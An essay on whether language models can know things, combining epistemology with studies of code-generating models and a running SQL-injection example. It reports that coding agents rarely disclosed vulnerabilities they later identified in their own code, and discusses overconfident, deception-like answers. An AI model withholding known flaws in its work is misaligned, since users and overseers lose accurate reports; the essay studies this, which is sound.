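# Do language models know what they produce? Attributing knowledge to neural networks

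## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that write text, including working code. People who build and study them routinely say that they know that Paris is the capital of France, how to sort a list, or that a certain piece of code is unsafe. Philosophers have argued about what knowledge is since Plato, mostly with humans in mind, and they disagree about whether the word fits a language model. The question matters in practice because models now write much of the software people rely on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI agents generate 75% of its new code. Some of the code models write has security holes, and a model that has just written one can often point it out when asked.

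### A login function with a hole in it

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that logs people into a website. The site keeps names and passwords in a database, and the function has to check whether the name and password a visitor typed belong together. It does so by sending the database a command in SQL, the standard language for such requests. The model builds the command like this:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
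        "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

The function works when Alice types her name and password. The database finds her entry and she gets in. But the code pastes whatever a visitor types straight into the command. Someone who enters `alice' --` as a name closes the quotation mark early, and most databases treat everything after two hyphens as a comment. The command then looks up the user called alice without checking the password, and the visitor gets in as Alice.

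Programmers call this flaw SQL injection. It has its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-89*, in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and the fix that the entry recommends is a parameterized query, in which placeholders stand where the user's text will go:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?",
           (name, password))
```

The database receives the command and the visitor's text separately, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. A real site would also scramble its stored passwords. The first version is insecure code, meaning code that does its job but contains a flaw an attacker could use.

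Five different things might be true of the model that wrote it.

1. It writes the flawed function, perhaps every time someone asks for a login page.
2. Its internal state differs depending on whether the code it is processing is the flawed version or the safe one.
3. Shown the function and asked whether it is safe, it answers "insecure".
4. It explains the flaw, repairs it, and says correctly what would happen if someone changed a given line.
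5. With no code in front of it, it describes itself as a model that tends to write insecure code.

A system can have one of these without another. A crude scanner that searches for plus signs next to SQL commands could label code "insecure" without being able to explain why. A model might describe itself as a careless programmer because people have written a lot about careless AI programmers, and still miss the vulnerability in this function.

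### How a model produces code

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the extended text.

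A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions of steps, the weights stay fixed. The model's activations are the numbers it computes from its weights and a particular input. It therefore uses the same weights for both login functions but computes different activations for each.

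Nothing in this procedure favours safe code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's report on its early code-writing model Codex, noted that the training data contained insecure code and that the model could pick up "bad habits" from it. A model could therefore write the flawed login function simply because many programmers had written similar ones, so the flawed output alone is no evidence that anything in the model registers the flaw.

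Developers usually turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Researchers can use the same technique to train a model to write insecure code, and then study the descriptions it generates of itself.

The fact that a system only predicts the next token does not show that it cannot know anything. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. To get further, we have to look at the activations and find out what the predictions depend on.

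### Reading the activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To test for information about security, they run many safe and flawed functions through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe then correctly sorts functions that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about security, or about something correlated with it.

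An ordinary probe tests only whether a model's activations carry information about a feature, which is not enough to show that they represent it. In the companion paper to their primer, Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. On the mainstream philosophical theories they describe, a pattern of activations represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects the model's behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and can misrepresent the feature.

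Steering addresses the effect on behaviour. Researchers change the activations while the model is running and watch whether the output changes. In its simplest form the method takes the average activations over a set of safe examples and subtracts the average over matching flawed ones:

*v* = average(safe) − average(flawed)

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. During generation, the researchers replace the activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change. A positive α should move the model towards safe code and a negative one towards flawed code.

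*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the login function. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, complete a web page that records orders for shares. When they pushed the model in the negative direction, it pasted the user's text into the SQL command, and when they pushed it in the positive direction, it wrote placeholders. This one case, which the researchers picked for display, shows that the direction *can* control the choice, but not whether the model relies on that direction when nobody is pushing.

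### One word for all five

Researchers have applied "know", or a closely related word, at all five points. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, complain that their field has used the term "somewhat haphazardly". On one common test, which measures only output, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". By a similar standard, a model that produces a working login function knows how to write one, even if the function has a security hole.

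Output can also suggest that a model has knowledge it failed to apply. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), recent frontier models produced safe code only 21.8% of the time on average when the prompt did not mention security. A plain request for secure code raised the figure to 84.3%. The paper infers that the models already had useful security knowledge. The inference is reasonable if knowledge means an ability that the right request brings out, since a general request for security does not include an explanation of what a parameterized query is.

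Others use the word for activations alone. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight code models using pairs of C programs, one vulnerable and one repaired. In 87–88% of pairs, the activations for the vulnerable program lay further along a common direction than those for the repaired version. They conclude that the models "understand vulnerability", though the models had not answered any questions about it. Wendlinger and colleagues likewise write that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while generating them. An earlier paper, cited in *Context or Knowledge* (2026), is titled *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying*. This title goes further by attributing knowledge to the internal state itself, and it is unclear whether the model is supposed to know as well.

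The verdict "insecure" looks more like what people ordinarily mean by knowing. Sun and colleagues had coding agents (models that can read files, edit them and run programs) fill in missing parts of real C and C++ projects. When an agent had written a vulnerable version, the researchers asked it to review its work with the question "Does it contain any bugs?" An answer counted only if it named the specific flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an older group of models, including GPT-4o, flagged 70 of 89 of their own vulnerable outputs. Both sets of figures cover only flawed code, so they don't show how often the same models would flag sound code.

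To assess explanation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, built a test of 6,382 questions from 456 published security rules. The questions cover what a rule states, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to apply it, and when it is relevant. They use both "knowledge" and "understanding" for what the test measures. But the questions have fixed answers, and picking the right answer about SQL injection requires less of a model than repairing the login function and predicting the effect of each change.

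Models can sometimes describe themselves accurately. In its discussion of self-knowledge, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". Other self-descriptions are less accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour from a description of the situation. The correlation between the predictions and what the models did was only +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the same models were asked about AI agents in general, the correlation was +0.16. A model can therefore say something true of itself that it would have said of any AI system.

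Experts disagree too, as this spread of uses would suggest. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, about the language models of the time. Among the philosophers, 54% said that such models do not know anything and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they do not and 34% said that they do. The two groups also preferred somewhat different definitions of knowledge, so part of the disagreement may have been about what the word means.

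### Kinds of knowledge

According to Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of*, "know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English, and it covers several things that philosophers distinguish.

Propositional knowledge is knowing *that* something is the case, for example that the login function is unsafe. Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as how to write a safe database query. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this contrast famous in 1949. *Knowing How* (2001) summarises his view as holding that know-how is an ability, while propositional knowledge is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. A model that reliably writes placeholders has at least something like the ability to write safe queries, but it does not follow that the model stands in any relation to the proposition "pasting in the user's text is unsafe".

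Understanding is grasping *why* something is so. People show it by explaining the thing, saying what would change it, and handling new cases. A manager can know from the security team that the login function is unsafe without understanding why.

Self-knowledge is knowledge about oneself, which for a model would include knowledge of its own tendencies. Awareness is the most ambiguous of these terms. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses "self-awareness" for the ability to describe or reason about one's own behaviour without explicit training to do so. In everyday speech, being aware of something often also suggests consciously experiencing it, and the ability to describe one's behaviour does not establish conscious experience.

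Four of the five facts about the login function fit naturally under one of these terms. Writing code goes with know-how, the verdict with propositional knowledge, the explanation with understanding, and the self-description with self-knowledge. The fifth, the difference in activations, is harder to place. A patient's blood can carry information about an infection, and a laboratory can read it, without the patient knowing that she is ill. Someone who says that a model knows about the hole because a probe can find a trace of it has to explain how the model differs from the patient.

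### Why the word matters

The choice of word matters because several serious charges seem to require a speaker who knows. On the usual view, a speaker lies only if he believes that what he says is false, so a false statement made in good faith is a mistake rather than a lie. Nobody can conceal a fact they are unaware of. Blame doesn't always require knowledge, since people blame a builder for a crack he should have noticed, but they judge him more harshly if he saw it and plastered over it.

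The coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually name the flaw in their code when asked, but they rarely volunteered it. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. The agents may have already known about the flaw when they handed over the code, in which case their silence looks like concealment, or they may not have checked for it until they were asked. The figures are consistent with both explanations because Sun and colleagues always asked after the code was finished.

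One way around the problem is to judge what a model says without deciding what it knows. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model's statement can fall short of the evidence behind it whether or not the model has a mind, and that training can produce deception-like patterns without any intention to deceive. This is enough to criticise an agent's assurance that a login function is safe. It is less useful to a developer who wants the agent to report the flaw, because the remedy depends on whether the agent noticed it. An agent that noticed the flaw needs training to disclose it, while one that never looked needs a review step before it finishes.

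## Truth, belief and justification

Someone who says that a model knows the login function is unsafe is crediting it with propositional knowledge. Philosophers long tried to say what such knowledge takes by listing conditions, and Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave the list its familiar form. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
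3. S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier wrote the list down in order to refute it. Most later theories keep the first two conditions and replace or supplement the third.

The truth condition is about the function. The function isn't safe, so no model can know that it is, however confident the model is. A model also doesn't have to master the word "know" to meet the condition. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested fifteen models of the time on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge, and concluded that the models lacked a robust grasp that knowing something requires it to be true. That is a weakness in handling sentences about knowledge, and a toddler may have the same weakness and still know where the biscuits are.

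Belief is harder to establish, because it is unclear whether anything inside a model counts as a belief. A workable substitute is an answer that the model gives consistently across different wordings of the question.

The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. A model that answers "insecure" about every function will be right about the login function, but it has no reason for its answer. On the traditional view, a justified believer has reasons available. In this case, they are that the code pastes the visitor's text into the command and that a quotation mark in the text can end the name early. A model that gives these reasons seems to meet the condition, provided that they led to its answer and it did not make them up afterwards.

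### Right for the wrong reason

Gettier showed that someone can have a justified true belief and still not know. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realise it. The conclusion is true, Smith believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because its truth depends on the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

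In Gettier's second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Both cases assume that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from that belief. These assumptions are hard to give up.

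The same thing can happen in a code review. Suppose the website lets only letters and digits through to the login function, using a filter in a file that the model hasn't seen. Quotation marks never reach the function, so nobody can attack it by SQL injection. But the programmer has added a line that writes every password to a log that all the staff can read. The model overlooks that line, sees that the visitor's text is pasted into the query, infers that injection is possible and answers that the function is unsafe. The answer is well supported, and it is true because of the log, but the model based it on a flaw that nobody can exploit.

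This answer would pass a test that scores only the word "insecure", but it would fail under the rule Sun and colleagues used to grade coding agents, which counted an answer only if it named the specific flaw.

### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) made justification depend on the belief's history rather than the believer's reasons. According to this view, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. Goldman added that the believer must not have ignored another reliable process that would have led them to give up the belief. The believer doesn't have to be able to explain why the process works, or even identify it.

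This suits language models, since researchers can count how often a model's verdicts are true without deciding whether it has reasons. But a detection rate alone doesn't tell us whether the verdict on the login function came from a reliable process. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra named the flaw in 75.8% of its own vulnerable programs. Suppose a model catches flaws at that rate and also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. If half of all functions are flawed, 94% of its "insecure" verdicts are true. If only one function in ten is flawed, the figure falls to 63%, with no change in the model. If the model instead raised false alarms on half of the sound functions, only 60% of its "insecure" verdicts would be true, even when half of all functions are flawed.

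Some philosophers think reliability is not enough for knowledge. In a 1980 paper, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judged the belief irrational because Norman himself had no reason to think it true. A model that reliably flags unsafe functions but produces nothing relevant when asked why would be in a similar position. A reliabilist can accept the comparison and still say that the model knows.

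### How often models guess

There are good figures on the reliability of models that answer factual questions from memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software engineering. The models have no tools or reference material, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the results into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two of the measures are:

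net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The second measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, describes this as guessing, though the measure can't distinguish a guess from a firm but mistaken belief.

The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6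 Astra.

The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. A reliabilist needs to know what share of the answers a model commits to are true. This can be calculated for four models from the published scores. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, and the others from the October article.

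| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Correct, out of correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | about 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | about 96% |

Fable 5.2 usually guesses when it is stuck, but it is stuck so rarely that most of what it asserts is true. Argon is more reliable when it answers, partly because it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly and declines most of the rest. Goldman set no exact threshold for justification, and allowed that a reliable process can sometimes fail. Argon's 96% is reliable by any ordinary standard. It is less clear whether Fable 5.2's 79% is enough, and people would probably judge it differently for a pub quiz than for a bank's login page.

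### Which process?

These figures don't settle whether a model knows that the login function is unsafe, because they describe only the process of answering hard factual questions from memory. The verdict on the function is also an instance of next-word prediction, of reviewing code, of reviewing Python code for SQL injection, and of reviewing this particular function. Each process has its own success rate. Next-word prediction also produces fiction, jokes and the flawed function itself, so it looks like a very unreliable way of arriving at truths. The narrowest process, reviewing this particular function, has only one case, so it is 100% reliable if the verdict is true and 0% reliable if it is false.

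Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it against reliabilism in a 1998 paper, arguing that the theory can't determine whether any belief is justified until someone specifies which type of process counts. The problem applies to people as well. When someone recognises a maple tree through a window, the process can be described as vision, as identifying trees by their leaves, or as looking through glass on a particular day.

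"Next-word prediction" is a poor description of the process whose reliability is being judged, because it applies equally to every output a model produces. Similarly, nobody assesses a doctor's diagnosis by asking how often the firing of neurons leads to truth. Rejecting the broadest description still leaves open which narrower one to use. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies led in the test's six domains, so even "answering factual questions" covers processes of unequal quality.

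One popular reply is that the relevant type of process is the one that actually caused the belief. For people, we mostly can't identify that process yet, but researchers can examine a model's internal workings. Fierro and colleagues suggest that such work might separate the mechanism by which a model recalls a fact from the one by which it guesses. Recalling and guessing would then be two processes with separate success rates, and the model's average over both would no longer matter. Someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the mechanisms. Another reply is to choose the type according to the purpose of the question. A developer who wants to rely on a model's reviews of database code should ask how often it is right about database code. This gives a usable answer, but it makes whether the model knows depend on who is asking.

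### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) dropped justification altogether. On its account, S knows that P if P is true, S believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- If P were false, S would not believe it.
- If P were true, S would believe it.

Nozick meant the last condition to require that S would still believe P if circumstances were slightly different and P remained true, so it adds a requirement even when P is already true. Someone who meets both conditions tracks the truth, much as a thermometer tracks the temperature.

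Researchers can test this more directly on a model than on a person, because they can ask a fresh copy the same question as often as they like. To test the first condition, they replace the pasted text in the login function with placeholders and ask again, and the verdict should change to "safe". To test the second, they keep the vulnerability but rewrite the code around it, for instance with Python's f-strings, which insert text into a command without plus signs. The verdict should stay "insecure".

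A model that calls everything insecure fails the first condition. The crude scanner that looks for plus signs next to SQL commands passes that condition here, since the repaired function contains none, but it fails the second because it would miss the same flaw written with an f-string. Tracking also gives the intuitive result in the password-log case. The function would be safe without the line that writes to the log, but the model would still call it unsafe, so it fails the first condition.

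Code can be safe in more than one way, however. If the original login function were safe, it might use placeholders, or it might paste in the text as before and rely on a filter in another file. A model that sees only the function would change its verdict in the first case but not in the second. Nozick's rule was to consider the situation most like the actual one, but it isn't obvious which of these two that is. Much as with the generality problem, the result depends on a choice that the theory leaves open.

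Nozick also accepted a consequence that many philosophers find hard to believe: someone can know a thing without knowing what obviously follows from it. For example, a model might track whether the code in a file is unsafe. If the code is unsafe, it follows that the file isn't a safe one whose copy was doctored to look unsafe to the model. But the model doesn't track whether such doctoring has happened, because it would give the same answers if it had.

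### Skill and motive

Virtue theories tie knowledge to the qualities of the knower. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa argues that knowledge is apt belief, and he explains aptness by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot skilfully, and apt if it hits *because* the archer shot skilfully. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back onto the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

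A model would then know that the login function is unsafe if its verdict were right because it was competent at spotting such flaws. Asking "What is wrong with this code?" is a bad test because the question implies that the code is flawed. A better test mixes flawed functions with safe ones, words the question neutrally, and checks whether the model picks out the line that makes the function unsafe. In later work Sosa added that a good hunter also chooses which shots to take. AA-Omniscience tests something similar by instructing models to answer only if they are confident, and by that standard Argon is far better than GPT-6.2 Astra at choosing which questions to answer.

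Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) sets a stricter standard, on which knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue, and these include the right motive, above all a desire for truth. Fierro and colleagues retell one of Zagzebski's examples, in which a judge who cares about justice follows an impeccable procedure and convicts the accused on fabricated evidence. Someone has secretly switched the accused with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The judge's good motive and procedure didn't bring about this success.

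On this account, a model knows that the function is unsafe only if something like concern for the truth led it to say so. *The Polite Liar* argues that current training works against such concern because the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones. It also argues that accurate internal confidence would not be enough. Its example is a model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, but states every answer without qualification, so its users cannot tell which ones to doubt.

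The paper's remedy is to treat humility as a disposition in a model's output, such as expressing doubt in proportion to the evidence or declining to answer. This makes virtue measurable but removes the motive, so the resulting account is closer to Sosa's theory than to Zagzebski's. The paper presents overconfidence as a structural result of training on human ratings. The gap between 4% and 59% among this autumn's models suggests that developers have more control over overconfidence than this explanation implies.

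### Knowledge without parts

By the end of the twentieth century, philosophers had proposed many repairs to the three conditions, and others had found counterexamples to most of them. Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) concluded that knowledge cannot be broken down into such conditions. Williamson treats knowing as a basic state of mind that a person can be in only towards truths, and uses it to explain belief and evidence. On his account, to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it, and a person's evidence is whatever they know.

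This gives us no list of conditions to check in a model, but it suggests looking at what knowledge explains. Williamson describes a burglar who ransacks a house all night because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had only believed this because someone told him falsely that the diamond was under the bed, he would have looked there, found nothing and gone home. Knowledge tends to survive discoveries that would end a belief that was true only by luck.

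In a similar experiment on the password-log case, someone tells the model about the filter in the other file. If the model based its verdict on injection alone, it should withdraw that verdict, although the function is still unsafe. A model that had detected the password logging would keep its verdict. This persistence is some evidence of knowledge, though a model that rarely revises its verdicts would show it too. Williamson's theory applies to a model only if the model has states of mind.

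### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro and colleagues turned five accounts of knowledge into conditions for a language model to know P. They count a model as believing P if it has high confidence in P compared with the alternatives.

| Philosopher they cite | A model knows that P if | For the login function |
|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | P is true, and the model believes P, believes everything that follows from P, and believes nothing that implies P is false | It calls the function unsafe and accepts every consequence, without a single conflicting answer |
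| Nozick | P is true, the model believes P, and there is a partly interpretable justification | It also gives correct steps leading to the verdict, or researchers trace the verdict to a training text |
| Williamson | The model's "knowledge bank" includes P | Researchers find the statement in a dedicated store |
| Zagzebski | P is true, the model believes P, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Researchers show that the verdict came from a source the model treats as reliable |
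| Austin | The model probably meets the Sartwell standard for P and for its relevant consequences | It is usually right on related questions, such as what typing `alice' --` would do |

Fierro and colleagues tried several of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with the statement "Platypuses are mammals". When asked, the model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, which is consistent, since mammals have hair or fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. They combined these last two answers into one belief, that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. This belief implies that platypuses are not mammals, so on the Sartwell definition the model doesn't know that they are.

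The same model met two other definitions of knowledge. One requires a justification, which the model gave when asked for a step-by-step explanation: it listed warm blood, fur and milk, mentioned the eggs, and said that platypuses belong to a small group of egg-laying mammals. The model also met the Austin definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases and so leads to mostly correct predictions.

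The model may not have failed here. People say that dogs have four legs without denying that three-legged dogs exist. If the model's "mammals do not lay eggs" was a generalisation of this kind, it didn't contradict anything. In the step-by-step answer, the model wrote that *most* other mammals bear live young, which supports this reading.

People would not pass the strict test either. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of. A careful author believes each sentence in her book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake, and these beliefs cannot all be true. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. The model's first answer contradicts the combined belief about eggs, so together they imply that Paris is not the capital of France. The model would then know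 nothing, and neither would any person with one contradictory belief. Sartwell, in the passage that Fierro and colleagues quote, requires only that anyone who holds a belief also have some related ones.

Nozick did not define knowledge as justified true belief, though that definition is credited to him. A footnote describes Gettier as challenging Nozick's definition, but Gettier was writing in 1963 about definitions by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. The definition credited to Williamson is even further from its source, because its formal version omits the rule that whatever is known is true, which is central to Williamson's theory.

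In the survey that accompanied the definitions, about 84% of the philosophers rejected the "Williamson" definition, but they were rejecting the idea of a knowledge bank. The philosophers most favoured the virtue definition, which 62% of them and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with. Fierro and colleagues admit that how to test a model for intellectual virtue is an open question, so this definition is also one of the hardest to apply.

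The researchers recruited the 105 volunteer respondents largely through mailing lists, and the respondents were judging the models of 2024. Only 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists thought that those models knew anything, but both groups were more open to the idea that language models could know things in principle. Among the philosophers, 24% said that they could and 33% that they could not, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Many of the doubters must therefore have objected to something about language models besides their not being human.

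## Whether a language model is the kind of thing that can know

Some critics think a language model is the wrong kind of thing to know anything, so they don't go through the conditions for knowledge. To them, asking whether its verdict on the login function is justified is like asking whether a map has good reasons for showing a road. At the other extreme, some philosophers think current models understand, believe and know in the same sense as people do.

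### Knowledge as an ability

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) take a position between these two by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A model shows instrumental knowledge that P if it produces P in response to an ordinary prompt and also responds sensibly to a wide range of other prompts. Worldly knowledge is the kind that people usually have. Someone has worldly knowledge that P only if P is about things in the real world and they grasp it by using a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of the things it represents, including what causes what.

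Yildirim and Paul give the example of balancing a ball on a box, which is easier than balancing a box on a ball. A person can work this out by imagining the two arrangements. When they asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. Someone picturing the objects would hardly notice the change of words. GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the two phrases were, a method that works better for phrases that are common in the training text.

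Learning to predict the next word might lead a language model to form a world model. It has far too few weights to memorise its training text, and representing how objects fall might be a compact way to predict text about falling objects. Yildirim and Paul admit that this involves "a leap of faith", but they cite an experiment in which something similar happened. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on games of Othello, written as lists of randomly chosen legal moves. The model never saw a board, but researchers could read the state of every square from its activations. When they altered the activations to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

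An Othello board has only 64 squares, and the model learned from more than a million examples. The evidence from ordinary language was much weaker. In one study of colour words, the similarities between colours in the models' internal representations correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with the similarities that people perceive. Computer code falls somewhere between Othello and ordinary language. A program follows exact rules, as a game does, and the prompt contains the whole login function, whereas it could only describe a physical object such as a ball. To have worldly knowledge that the function is unsafe, a model would have to represent how a database reads a command, which is a much smaller task than representing how physical objects behave.

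Most accounts of knowledge require belief, so anyone who grants models instrumental knowledge has to say how much a belief involves. On the thinnest reading, a model believes that the login function is unsafe if it tends to say so when asked. GPT-4 would then have believed both that a ball is easier to balance on a box than a box on a ball, and that a sphere is harder to balance on a cube than a cube on a sphere. On a richer reading, the belief must also affect what the model does elsewhere. For example, the model would predict that an attack on the function would succeed, and would stop pasting visitors' text into later queries.

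The definition of instrumental knowledge excludes the crude scanner that searches for plus signs, because the scanner has no other abilities. But the definition doesn't require P to be connected to the rest of the model's behavior. A model that calls the function unsafe and then copies it into the next file would still have instrumental knowledge of the flaw. Instrumental knowledge is therefore easy to test for, but a poor predictor of what the model will do next.

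### Maps, abacuses and agents

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, a short reply from 2024, refuse to grant models even this much. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and they say the same about an abacus and arithmetic. Their argument has three premises:

1. Language models are models, and models are tools. The people who make and use a tool have knowledge, and the tool has none.
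2. Prediction, however good, does not give a grasp of what makes things happen.
3. Only agents can know anything, and language models are not agents.

The comparison with maps makes the first premise look more obvious than it is. A map does nothing until someone reads it, and a person has to move every bead on an abacus, but a language model can process a function that nobody has written before and output an assessment of it. Being a tool doesn't rule out knowledge either, since a shepherd uses a sheepdog to gather sheep and the dog knows where the sheep are.

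But Goddu and colleagues also think that a model's answers are true and relevant only by our standards, because it performs our tasks and none of its own. They seem right about relevance, since it is the developer who cares about passwords. The truth of an answer, however, doesn't depend on our standards, since the database determines whether `alice' --` gets a visitor past the password check, regardless of anyone's interests.

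They illustrate the second premise with coloured lights on a wall that repeat the sequence green, yellow, red. Someone can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or that the pattern would stop without it. On their account, people get the idea of one thing *making* another happen from their own actions and from watching others act. They also object to the label "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists usually apply to animals that have learned what their own actions bring about, such as a rat that presses a lever to get food.

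Observation alone can fail to show what causes what, because different causes can produce the same pattern. But a model's training text also includes many reports of what happened when someone changed something, such as how an attack stopped working after a programmer put placeholders in a query. Developers now also train models by having them write programs, running the programs against tests and reinforcing whatever passes, so the consequences of a model's outputs shape its later outputs. This is close to the lever-pressing that Goddu and colleagues regard as the source of instrumental knowledge in the proper sense.

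How much a model can learn in this way depends on what the tests check. A typical test of the login function would check that Alice can log in with the right password but not with a wrong one. The flawed version passes both checks. A model trained only on such tests gets feedback on whether its code works but not on whether it is safe, so the training gives us more reason to think it understands what makes code work than what makes code vulnerable.

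An agent can also run its own experiments. Suppose a coding agent starts the website on a test machine, enters `alice' --` as a name, and gets in. It rewrites the query with placeholders, tries again, and is refused. It has changed one thing and observed the difference, which someone who only watches cannot do. A critic who says that the agent is merely predicting text at every step would need to explain why an intervention doesn't count when prediction produces it.

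The third premise depends on what an agent is. In software, an agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and adjusts its actions to the results. The coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested fit this description. Goddu and colleagues use a more demanding sense, describing people as social, biological organisms who make the differences they need and want to make in their lives. As far as anyone can tell, a coding agent loses nothing if it fails to repair the login page.

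The disagreement is therefore about whether a knower needs to have something at stake, and Goddu and colleagues offer no separate argument that it does. A thought experiment in Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) suggests that a knower at least doesn't have to act. Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the weather but cannot do anything about it or anything else. They seem to know when it is raining. But they also have experiences and hopes. A system that acts may have neither, so the example gives only limited support to the claim that such a system can know.

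### Continuing a text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues only about the bare model, without the software around it. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the bare model continues with "Neil Armstrong". It completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire", and it follows "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and the rhyme hardly states a fact at all, but the model produces all three completions the same way, by working out which words are likely to come next.

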